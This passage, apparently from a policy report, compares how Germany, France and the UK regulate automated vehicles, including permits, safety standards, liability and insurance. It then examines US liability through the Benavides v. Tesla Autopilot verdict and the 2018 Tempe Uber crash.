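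The ordinance originally required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. This seems excessive for someone who mainly judges traffic, and an experienced bus controller might do the job better. The federal government promised in its 2024 strategy to review the requirement.

### Remote driving is a separate activity

German law treats a remote driver, who steers and brakes over a video link, as the vehicle's driver. The 2021 Act doesn't cover remote driving because it assumes that the system performs the driving task. The government therefore wrote a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial.

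Remote driving also requires a KBA permit for the vehicle and an approved operating area, and the remote driver must meet further requirements. If the connection fails, the vehicle must stop by itself and turn on its hazard lights.

A company could combine the two activities, for example by having a remote driver take an automated shuttle from the edge of its operating area to the depot. But the company would need permission under both sets of rules, and each remote driver could handle only one vehicle at a time. Companies are therefore more likely to use remote driving to deliver hire cars or recover stranded vehicles than to run a large taxi fleet.

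### Moia in Hamburg

Alike, a well-funded project in Hamburg with federal support, is one example of testing under these laws. It planned for up to 20 automated vehicles and includes an automated version of the ID. Buzz electric van from Moia, a Volkswagen subsidiary that runs shared taxis. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* reports that Moia and the city's transport company, Hochbahn, continued their tests after the trial was due to end.

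On 15 July 2026 Moia opened rides in its self-driving vans to selected Hamburg residents who had registered (trend, *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen*, 2026). The service covers Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek, and Moia planned to use up to ten vans (Tageblatt, *Hamburg*, 2026). The rides are free, and a safety operator travels in each van (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026).

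This is still a trial. The Act allows the KBA to permit testing before a vehicle has its full operating permit, as long as someone supervises on site. To remove the operators and run a regular service, Moia needs clearance for the finished vehicle, Hamburg's approval for driverless use in those three districts, and registration based on both. To charge fares, it also needs a passenger transport licence.

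The vehicle isn't in series production yet, so the permits don't explain all of the delay. Volkswagen plans to start building it in Hannover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). Hauslbauer (2026), a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, also lists the lack of production-ready vehicles as a challenge, though she describes regular operation as imminent.

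Hamburg has more influence over these services than most cities because it is also a state, so its own officials approve operating areas. For years it focused on local projects such as Moia's. It then invited eight robotaxi companies to talks on 4 November 2026 about who may operate in the city and on what terms (Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*). Munich, where Waymo wants to start a commercial service towards the end of 2027, is not a state, so Bavaria decides on the operating area there.

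### The German strategy

The German federal government's strategy, *Die Zukunft fährt autonom* (December 2024), concentrates on public transport and freight and sets goals with target dates.

| Date | Goal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Find ways, with the states, to fund automated public transport | Federal programmes exist; plans for jointly funded model regions were still unsettled in February 2026 |
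| 2026 | Move from trials to regular operation | Not met; most projects were still trials in September |
| 2027 | Help companies to offer competitive public transport services | Volkswagen plans to start series production |
| 2028 | Create the world's largest connected operating area | Not yet due |
| 2030 | Make automated driving a fixed part of the transport system | Not yet due |

The 2026 goal was very ambitious because the strategy defines regular operation as a permanent, widespread standard service outside test projects. Even a successful Waymo launch in Munich would not meet that definition. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr*, reporting on a successful test drive in Berlin in June 2026, suggests that such vehicles could enter service from 2028.

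The 2028 goal is the most interesting because it would link motorways with cities and so avoid a patchwork of small areas. To meet it, the government would need the states, the municipalities and the motorway company to cooperate. It has already had trouble organising a smaller project, the model regions for automated driving promised by the coalition that took office in 2025. State transport ministers agreed that October to set up a working group. When members of parliament asked where the regions would be, when they would open and how much money they would get, the government told them to wait for the group's results (Bundesregierung's *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (2026)).

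Three German federal ministries paid out about €642 million for research from 2016 until the strategy appeared, and companies and researchers tested their technology at 26 sites. General Motors spent more than ten times as much on Cruise alone. The strategy relies mainly on private investment and makes any new federal spending subject to the budget.

The Bundesregierung's June 2026 answer to parliament, *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (2026), lists the current programmes. The largest is a €209 million transport technology programme that runs until June 2027. A €128 million programme for automated public transport ends in December 2026, when regular services were due to begin under the strategy. The government said it was no longer funding any test sites.

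With €32.6 million from August 2026 to March 2030, the developers of a newer project will build common software that connects vehicles from different manufacturers to public transport control centres. A city could then change its vehicle supplier without replacing its booking and dispatch systems.

When asked for measurable targets for 2030, the government referred to the strategy, which contains no target for the number of vehicles or passengers. This will make it hard to tell whether the 2030 goal has been met. The government also said it did not plan to let the authorities stop or redirect automated vehicles in an emergency. California already allows its emergency officials to order fleets out of an area.

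In its strategy, the government prefers shared rides in cities, where they can add to buses and trains, and sees a role for individual robotaxis in thinly populated areas. Waymo plans the opposite in Munich, so the government may have to choose between the services it wants and the ones that companies are willing to pay for.

### France approves a system and its route

France created its framework through an ordinance of 14 April 2021 and a decree of 29 June 2021. The ordinance sets out who is criminally responsible when the system is driving. For driverless passenger services, the decree regulates an "automated road transport system", which includes the vehicles, the control centre, any roadside equipment, the operating and maintenance rules, and a predefined route or zone.

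The French approach to driverless shuttles comes from the rules for trams and metros. Regulators assess a metro train together with its tunnels, signals and control room, and the French rules treat a driverless shuttle in much the same way. The state body that oversees these shuttles also supervises ski lifts and guided transport.

The safety evidence builds up in three files:

1. The **design file** describes the technical system and the conditions it can handle, without tying it to one place.
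2. The **preliminary safety file** applies that system to the chosen route or zone and explains how the operator will control the risks there.
3. The **safety file** shows, before passengers board, that the finished service meets the safety objectives.

At each stage, an independent, state-approved assessor gives an opinion. The organiser of the service, typically a local public transport authority, then decides whether to open it. Once the service is running, the operator must maintain a safety management system and report on its performance.

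The service must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, for passengers, staff and everyone else on the road. If a shuttle replaces a bus, the bus is the obvious comparison. That sets a demanding standard, because buses are already much safer for their passengers than cars. The requirement is harder to apply to a new taxi service with no obvious equivalent.

French remote staff have a similar role to Germany's technical supervisor. They can order, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve one that the system suggests, or choose a different route, but the system still drives.

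France first published its national strategy in 2018, and the 2022–2025 version aims for 100 to 500 automated passenger services by 2030. Unlike the German goals, this target is numerical, but it counts services instead of vehicles. Two minibuses running between a railway station and a business park would count as much as a fleet of 500 taxis. The French procedure also works best for small fixed routes, so France could reach its target with few driverless vehicles.

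### Moving to a second city or across the border

A company expanding to another city in Germany or France has to repeat only part of the approval process. If Moia moved from Hamburg to Munich, its vehicle permit would remain valid, but the company would need a new operating area. In France, a company expanding from Lyon to Lille could reuse its design file but would need new safety files for the local roads.

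The German system suits companies that want to deploy the same vehicle in many places. The KBA assesses the vehicle once, and the operating area can cover whole districts, so taxis can choose their own routes. However, the 16 states may interpret the rules differently. The federal government has promised simpler recognition of areas similar to ones already approved, and standard models that municipalities can copy. This would help a great deal, since similar areas should take less time to assess.

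The French system works well when a city knows what service it wants. The assessor examines the vehicles, roads and control centre together, which makes it easier to spot a danger that two separate authorities in Germany might each miss. A bus operator can also fit the service into its existing timetable and staffing. The system is harder for a robotaxi company that wants to add streets every few weeks, because a substantial change requires more safety work. French law allows zones, so this kind of expansion is possible, but the procedure suits slow, carefully planned growth.

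Private cars fit badly into both systems. An owner who wants a car to drive itself to a holiday home can't employ a technical supervisor or ask every authority along the way to approve the roads. Bitkom wants Germany to change its rules to make Level 4 functions in private cars realistic.

Operating across the border is even harder. A driverless shuttle between Strasbourg and Kehl, on opposite banks of the Rhine, would need both a French safety file and a German operating area. Germany can accept a foreign vehicle permit if the KBA judges it equivalent, but this doesn't cover approval of the roads. The operator would also need remote staff who met both countries' requirements. A short route like this would be a good test of the coordination that ministers promised in June 2026, because the two authorities could assess the same few kilometres together.

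## The United Kingdom: the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Germany and France require approval of the specific roads that a driverless service will use. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the Secretary of State for Transport will authorise a vehicle for use in Great Britain and specify in the same decision where it may drive itself. The Act also makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes the Act's passage in May 2024 as relatively uncontroversial. Most of the Act is not due to take effect until the second half of 2027, and its main provisions don't cover Northern Ireland.

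### The Law Commissions' review

The Act grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, asked for the review in 2018, according to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* (2022). British law placed nearly every duty connected with a moving car on its driver. Software can keep to a speed limit, but it can't buy insurance or make a child wear a seat belt, so the Commissions had to decide which duties should stay with a person.

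They held three consultations, on safety and liability, on passenger services, and on a complete system of regulation. Their joint report of 26 January 2022 made these main recommendations:

- The law should draw a clear line between driver assistance and self-driving (Highways News' *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022)).
- A vehicle should count as self-driving only if it is safe when no human is watching the road.
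- The person in the driving seat should not face prosecution for how an authorised car drives (Solicitors Journal's *Report proposes 'users-in-charge' of self-driving cars should not be liable* (2022)).
- Companies and their senior managers should face criminal liability for hiding safety information.

The barrister Lucy McCormick, who helped write the Bar Council's response to the consultation, read the report as shifting accountability from the human driver to systems of safety assurance (McCormick (2022), *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*).

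Parliament adopted all four recommendations but went further than the Commissions on the safety standard. The Commissions had consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended only that the Secretary of State be required to publish a standard.

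The government's 2022 strategy paper, *Connected and Automated Mobility 2025*, proposed to hold automated vehicles to the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver. Of those who responded to the proposal, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Parliament then made this standard the legal minimum. Under the Act, the Secretary of State's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The strategy was too optimistic about timing, since 2025 passed without the main authorisation system in force.

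### The self-driving test and the marketing ban

To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature designed to drive it autonomously, and that feature must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It travels "legally" if the risk of it breaking traffic law is acceptably low.

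The test result depends on place and conditions. A car might pass for motorways in dry weather but fail for city streets, and its authorisation must specify where and when each feature satisfies the test. The vehicle also needs type approval, and the government plans to use the new United Nations rules for this.

A system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road should fail the Act's self-driving test, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out. Under the Act, the government decides whether a car is self-driving, whereas the SAE levels largely leave that decision to the manufacturer. A company can still avoid the test by telling drivers to keep watching the road, because the test applies only to features intended to work without supervision.

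The Act's marketing offences limit the advantage of doing this. Ministers can reserve words and symbols for authorised vehicles. A business also commits an offence if its marketing is likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and company directors can be liable too. The offences apply to advertising produced anywhere if users in Great Britain are likely to see it.

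Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would be an obvious test case, because "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". Tesla could argue that its warnings to drivers were a reasonable precaution against confusion, which is a defence under the Act. The offences don't cover a private owner who posts a video of himself asleep at the wheel, though such videos may mislead other drivers just as badly.

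### Who answers for the vehicle

The Act divides responsibility among three roles.

| Role | Who it could be | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer or software developer | Keeping the vehicle able to pass the self-driving test |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A taxi or delivery company | Detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody on board is responsible |
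| User-in-charge | The person in the driving seat | Taking over on request, and a driver's duties other than driving |

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised entity, which must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If one company builds a car and another writes its software, the regulator still has a single company to hold responsible for the car's driving.

A private car that drives itself only on motorways needs a user-in-charge, while a driverless taxi needs a licensed operator. The Act does not prevent the authorised entity from also being the operator. Germany's law sets out daily checks and a technical supervisor's tasks, but the British Act leaves such details to regulations. Using a vehicle on the road with neither a person able to control it nor a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

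The Act also covers the handover from system to human, which makes Level 3 difficult. When a car issues a "transition demand", the user-in-charge must have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time, give another alert when it runs out, and deal safely with a user who has not responded. Regulations will have to define "enough time" in a way that engineers can test.

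### A speeding car and a worn tyre

Suppose an authorised car is driving itself at 40 mph and misses a sign that lowers the limit to 30. The user-in-charge has committed no offence, because speeding arises from the way the car is driven. But the car has committed a "traffic infraction", which the Act defines as anything that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person were in control. The Secretary of State can order the authorised entity to correct the problem, fine the entity or suspend the car's authorisation.

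The user-in-charge loses this immunity after failing to take over by the end of a transition period. If the car then speeds, that person can be guilty, unless it speeds because it failed to deal safely with the missed handover. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user-in-charge chooses to leave the car where it is parked. It also doesn't protect someone who has tampered with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions.

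Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The best evidence will usually be the car's data, which the authorised entity may hold. Ministers can require companies to share data, but the Act doesn't give an accused driver a right to it. The regulations should create that right, because without it an innocent person's defence may depend on the company whose software caused the offence.

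If the car keeps to the speed limit but one tyre has worn below the legal tread depth, the immunity doesn't apply, because a tyre's condition isn't part of how the car is driven. The law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so the police can deal with them as they would with any driver who has a bald tyre.

If the tyre's danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the system was switched on, the user-in-charge also commits a new offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies. A tyre punctured by a nail halfway through the journey would not meet this test. The division is sensible because an owner can inspect a tyre but cannot practically inspect the driving software. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such duty, and the operator would have to deal with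 the tyre.

### Sanctions and no-blame investigations

Once vehicles are in service, the Secretary of State must monitor their performance and publish a report every year. When a car breaks a traffic law or a company breaks the rules, the Secretary of State can issue three kinds of notice:

- A **compliance notice** requires the company to prevent the problem from happening again.
- A **redress notice** requires it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or even "annoyance" to road users.
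- A **monetary penalty notice** imposes a fine, with a maximum that ministers will set and may link to turnover.

If a driverless taxi blocked a junction, a British regulator could make the company compensate the people it delayed, whereas a California police officer can only issue a notice with no set penalty. Linking the maximum fine to turnover would also make it harder for a large company to treat fines as a minor expense.

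The Secretary of State can suspend an authorisation or change its conditions after a single traffic infraction. In urgent cases, the Secretary of State can suspend first and hear from the company afterwards. Texas allows this only when a company has failed to update its paperwork. Companies can appeal to a tribunal if they think a decision is unreasonable.

The Act punishes the kind of concealment that California's regulators alleged against Cruise. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information that the law requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of crash and such a crash then kills or seriously injures someone. Ministers can require a company to nominate a person to be responsible for its information. That person can be prosecuted along with the company,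 so they have a strong reason to check what the company tells the regulator. Both have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions.

Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without deciding who was to blame. Britain already has such inspectors for air, rail and marine accidents. The new inspectors can investigate near misses, search premises with a warrant, and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on it.

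No-blame investigation works best when engineers can admit mistakes freely. The Act leaves ministers to decide whether courts can use the inspectors' reports as evidence. If courts can, companies may tell the inspectors as little as possible, and other manufacturers will learn less from each crash.

### The insurer pays first

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) requires insurers to pay for injuries and most property damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, and so avoids what could be a long dispute with a manufacturer that holds most of the evidence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2018) notes that the person in the automated car's driving seat can claim, as can passengers, pedestrians and other drivers.

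Suppose an automated car drifts into a motorcycle, injuring the rider and the person in the driving seat. The insurer pays both. Once a judgment, arbitration or agreement has settled the amount, the insurer can recover money from anyone else liable to the injured people, such as the manufacturer, if a sensor was defective, or another motorist who forced the car to swerve. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, the injured people get the difference.

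The rule has several exceptions:

- **Shared fault.** A victim who was partly to blame receives less.
- **Switching on at the wrong time.** The person in charge receives nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was inappropriate.
- **Software.** A policy can exclude the insured person's own claim if the accident resulted from software changes that they knew about and the policy prohibited. It can do the same if they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but can recover the money from the person at fault as far as the policy allows.
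- **Property.** The rule doesn't cover damage to the automated car itself, goods it carries for payment, or property in the insured person's care.

Public bodies that are exempt from compulsory insurance must pay as owners if they have no policy.

The victim still has to show that the automated vehicle at least partly caused the accident, and the 2018 Act doesn't define "caused". If a child runs into the road and no driver could have stopped in time, the child's family and the insurer may well disagree about whether the car caused the collision. Once the insurer has paid the victim, it faces the difficult task of recovering the money from the manufacturer. It is better equipped for this than an injured motorcyclist, but Britain has not matched the EU's new product liability rules, which expressly cover software. If insurers can't recover their money, car owners will pay for manufacturers'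 mistakes through their premiums.

The 2018 rule applies to vehicles on a government list. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the Law Commissions advised extending it to every vehicle authorised as self-driving. The 2024 Act does this by replacing the list with authorisation. A taxi with a safety driver falls outside the rule under both systems because a person still needs to monitor it, so anyone it injures would have to make an ordinary claim.

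### How safe is careful and competent?

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, contains a draft with ten principles. They cover traffic law, vehicle control, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictable behaviour, safety for all road users, vulnerable people, emergency services, the system's limits and local conditions. According to the law firm CMS, the consultation closed on 9 September.

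The draft sets the standard at the legal minimum, that of a careful and competent human driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The department replied that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average ones, and that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure. It also argued that asking for more than the UN rules require would delay vehicles that could save lives.

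To support its case, the department cites Waymo's research in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than with human drivers. This is good evidence that an automated fleet can be safer than ordinary drivers, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful ones. The department also accepts that the results come from a single operator outside the UK. If anything, the results suggest that a higher standard may be achievable, at least for the best company.

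In six public workshops, participants gave the standard moderate support and were more accepting once they knew that it meant better than average. They also found its wording ambiguous. The department addresses this by judging behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving safe margins. Two government agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for pilot schemes.

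One workshop participant and one respondent to the call for evidence suggested a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because small pilots produce too little data, police collision records are incomplete, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These are good reasons not to use a number when authorising a new vehicle, but they are weaker for the annual reports, which could compare crash rates once fleets are large enough.

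Under the draft's sixth principle, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. An overall fall in deaths could hide such an increase, for example if a fleet protected its passengers very well but hit more cyclists. The tenth principle requires comparisons with human drivers to reflect British drivers and similar roads, so American mileage alone should not be enough.

### Early permits and the London pilots

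In June 2025 the government brought forward commercial pilots by a year, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. To allow this, it put the Act's provisions on passenger permits into force early, on 15 May 2026. The rest of the Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027.

Until then, a company that wants to run a driverless taxi needs a vehicle special order, which allows the use of a vehicle that doesn't meet all the normal rules. The company must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and is protected against cyberattacks, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. To charge passengers, it also needs a passenger permit, which replaces the usual taxi, private hire or bus licensing. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, permits last up to five years and the government is not charging fees for now.

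The government can grant a permit for a taxi-like service only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. The authority has six weeks to reply, and it is treated as consenting if it doesn't reply or if it refuses without giving written reasons. The government must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service would substantially affect. This gives British cities considerably more influence than San Francisco or Austin have, though mostly before the service begins.

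London's first public robotaxi service operates under private hire law rather than the new permits. In August 2026 Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed cars with software from the British company Wayve as private hire vehicles (Ingham, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, 2026). Uber and Wayve launched rides on 3 September with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Private hire law requires that driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). The service therefore tests the software and public demand, but not the legal arrangements for a car with nobody in charge.

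The law only partly explains the delay. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, also blames disputes within TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. The cars still carried licensed drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, calls for TfL to have the power to issue permits itself, and to withdraw them and limit fleet sizes under the 2027 rules. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London, and heard evidence of hesitant cars and poor interactions with emergency services. The government argues that national permits give businesses the confidence to invest (Department for Transport,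 2026). This is a weak reason to deny TfL control over fleet size, since the number of cars affects buses and congestion on streets TfL already manages.

The committee also criticised the trial vehicles for not being wheelchair-accessible, and pointed out that without a driver there would be nobody to help older or disabled passengers. The government has set up an advisory panel on accessibility. Every permit must also require its holder to report on how it meets these passengers' needs, but a company could publish such a report without owning any accessible cars. Private hire drivers told the committee they feared for their livelihoods, and the committee asked TfL to seek funding for a fair transition. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent to driverless services, but had given no date for it by October.

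## Liability in the United States: Benavides v. Tesla and the law of driverless crashes

In Britain, an insurer must pay the victim of an automated car first and can then pursue whoever was at fault. The United States has no national rule like this. In some states, no-fault insurance covers limited medical costs, but beyond that an injured person normally has to sue under state law and prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective. In August 2025 a Miami jury became the first to find Tesla's Autopilot defective, according to Law360. That case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, involved a driver assistance system and a driver who wasn't watching the road, so it resolves only some of the legal questions a driverless crash would raise.

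### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The system kept steering, and the display warned him that cruise control would not brake.

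About a minute after that warning, the car reached a T-junction while McGee was reaching for his phone, which he had dropped. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. McGee accepted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at that speed.

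McGee had stopped paying attention before. Autopilot locks out drivers who repeatedly ignore its prompts, and it had locked him out 23 times in three months. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout.

### The claims and the evidence

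Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla on four grounds. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the claims, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. Most bystanders would have the same problem, since they rarely know what a manufacturer has told its customers.

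Bloom let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving out that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiffs alleged three design faults.

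| Alleged fault | Plaintiffs' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | The manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, and General Motors already blocked its own system elsewhere | At Level 2, the driver decides where to use the system |
| It did not keep drivers attentive | McGee could restart it soon after a lockout | It met industry standards, and no car can be foolproof |
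| It did not warn or brake | The car had detected the obstacles | It was built to react to vehicles ahead in its lane, and no 2019 car would have stopped |

Tesla's answer on braking is fairly strong, especially because McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Its answer on where drivers could use the system is weaker, because General Motors had shown that a carmaker could restrict this. Tesla (2025) objected in its motion for a new trial that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a 2019 car with all the features they wanted. But a single missing feature can make a design defective if its absence helped to cause the injury.

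Causation was harder to prove. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. But they argued that the system had made him complacent, and one thought that the stricter lockouts Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs needed evidence that the defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the crash, but didn't have to eliminate every other possibility.

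On warnings, Tesla pointed out that each time drivers switched on automatic steering, the car told them to keep their hands on the wheel. It also argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was the narrower one of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop for stop signs, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

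Tesla's marketing gave that belief some support. Tesla had stated in a video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, suggested that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe. NHTSA later found the name "Autopilot" misleading. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is only 7%, but it would be many drivers across a large fleet.

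There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. The marketing was therefore better evidence of what ordinary consumers might expect than of why McGee looked away.

### From $129 million to $243 million

According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's family. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

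Tesla's share of the compensation is 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides this into $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla does not owe the $86.43 million assigned to McGee.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee's fault did not reduce this sum, so Tesla owes $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million. The $329 million in some early headlines includes the punitive award and the full $129 million. Tesla had rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

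### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

The business lobby's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla would have faced less risk if it had left out driver assistance, and that juries judge old designs with hindsight. Hindsight is a real danger when a 2025 jury assesses a 2019 car, but Florida law tries to prevent it by requiring juries to use the knowledge available when the car was made. The verdict also doesn't have to discourage driver assistance, because a manufacturer can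 reduce its risk by limiting where the system works instead of leaving it out.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In *Tesla v. Banner*, another fatal Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court ruled them out in February 2025 because Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry standards. Bloom considered that case different because its evidence was less developed. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had evidence that federal investigators had warned Tesla about the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and that Tesla could have prevented such use. However, federal judges usually have to follow state appeals courts on state law, so the Eleventh Circuit may give *Banner* more weight than Bloom did.

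Even if punitive damages are allowed, the award may be too high. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. Tesla wants the court to apply the cap only to Tesla's share of that amount. The Chamber cites a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with compensatory damages after they had been reduced for fault, which is a good argument for a lower cap. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the compensatory damages Tesla owes.

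| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal compensation | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

The appeals court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it to reverse the judgment or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

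The company has had more success against customers who say it misled them. In October 2026, an appeals court threw out an order that had let California owners bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

### What changes without a driver

*Benavides* helps people injured by driver-assistance systems because it shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not necessarily excuse the manufacturer. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was also the first such case with a third-party victim. But other courts do not have to follow a jury's verdict, and an Eleventh Circuit ruling on Florida law would not bind courts in California or Arizona.

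The plaintiffs' main theory, that Autopilot encouraged a human to stop supervising it, also has little relevance to a driverless taxi. A Waymo passenger has nothing to supervise, so warnings and driver monitoring don't matter. There is also no driver to take 67% of the blame, although a court could still assign some fault to another motorist or to the victim. The dispute would be about whether the ADS drove badly, which the *Benavides* jury could largely avoid deciding.

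### Criminal responsibility after the Tempe crash

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, raised the separate question of whether anyone should go to prison when a test vehicle kills someone. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to be watching the road but was looking down.

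The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found serious faults in Uber's software. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid false alarms, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

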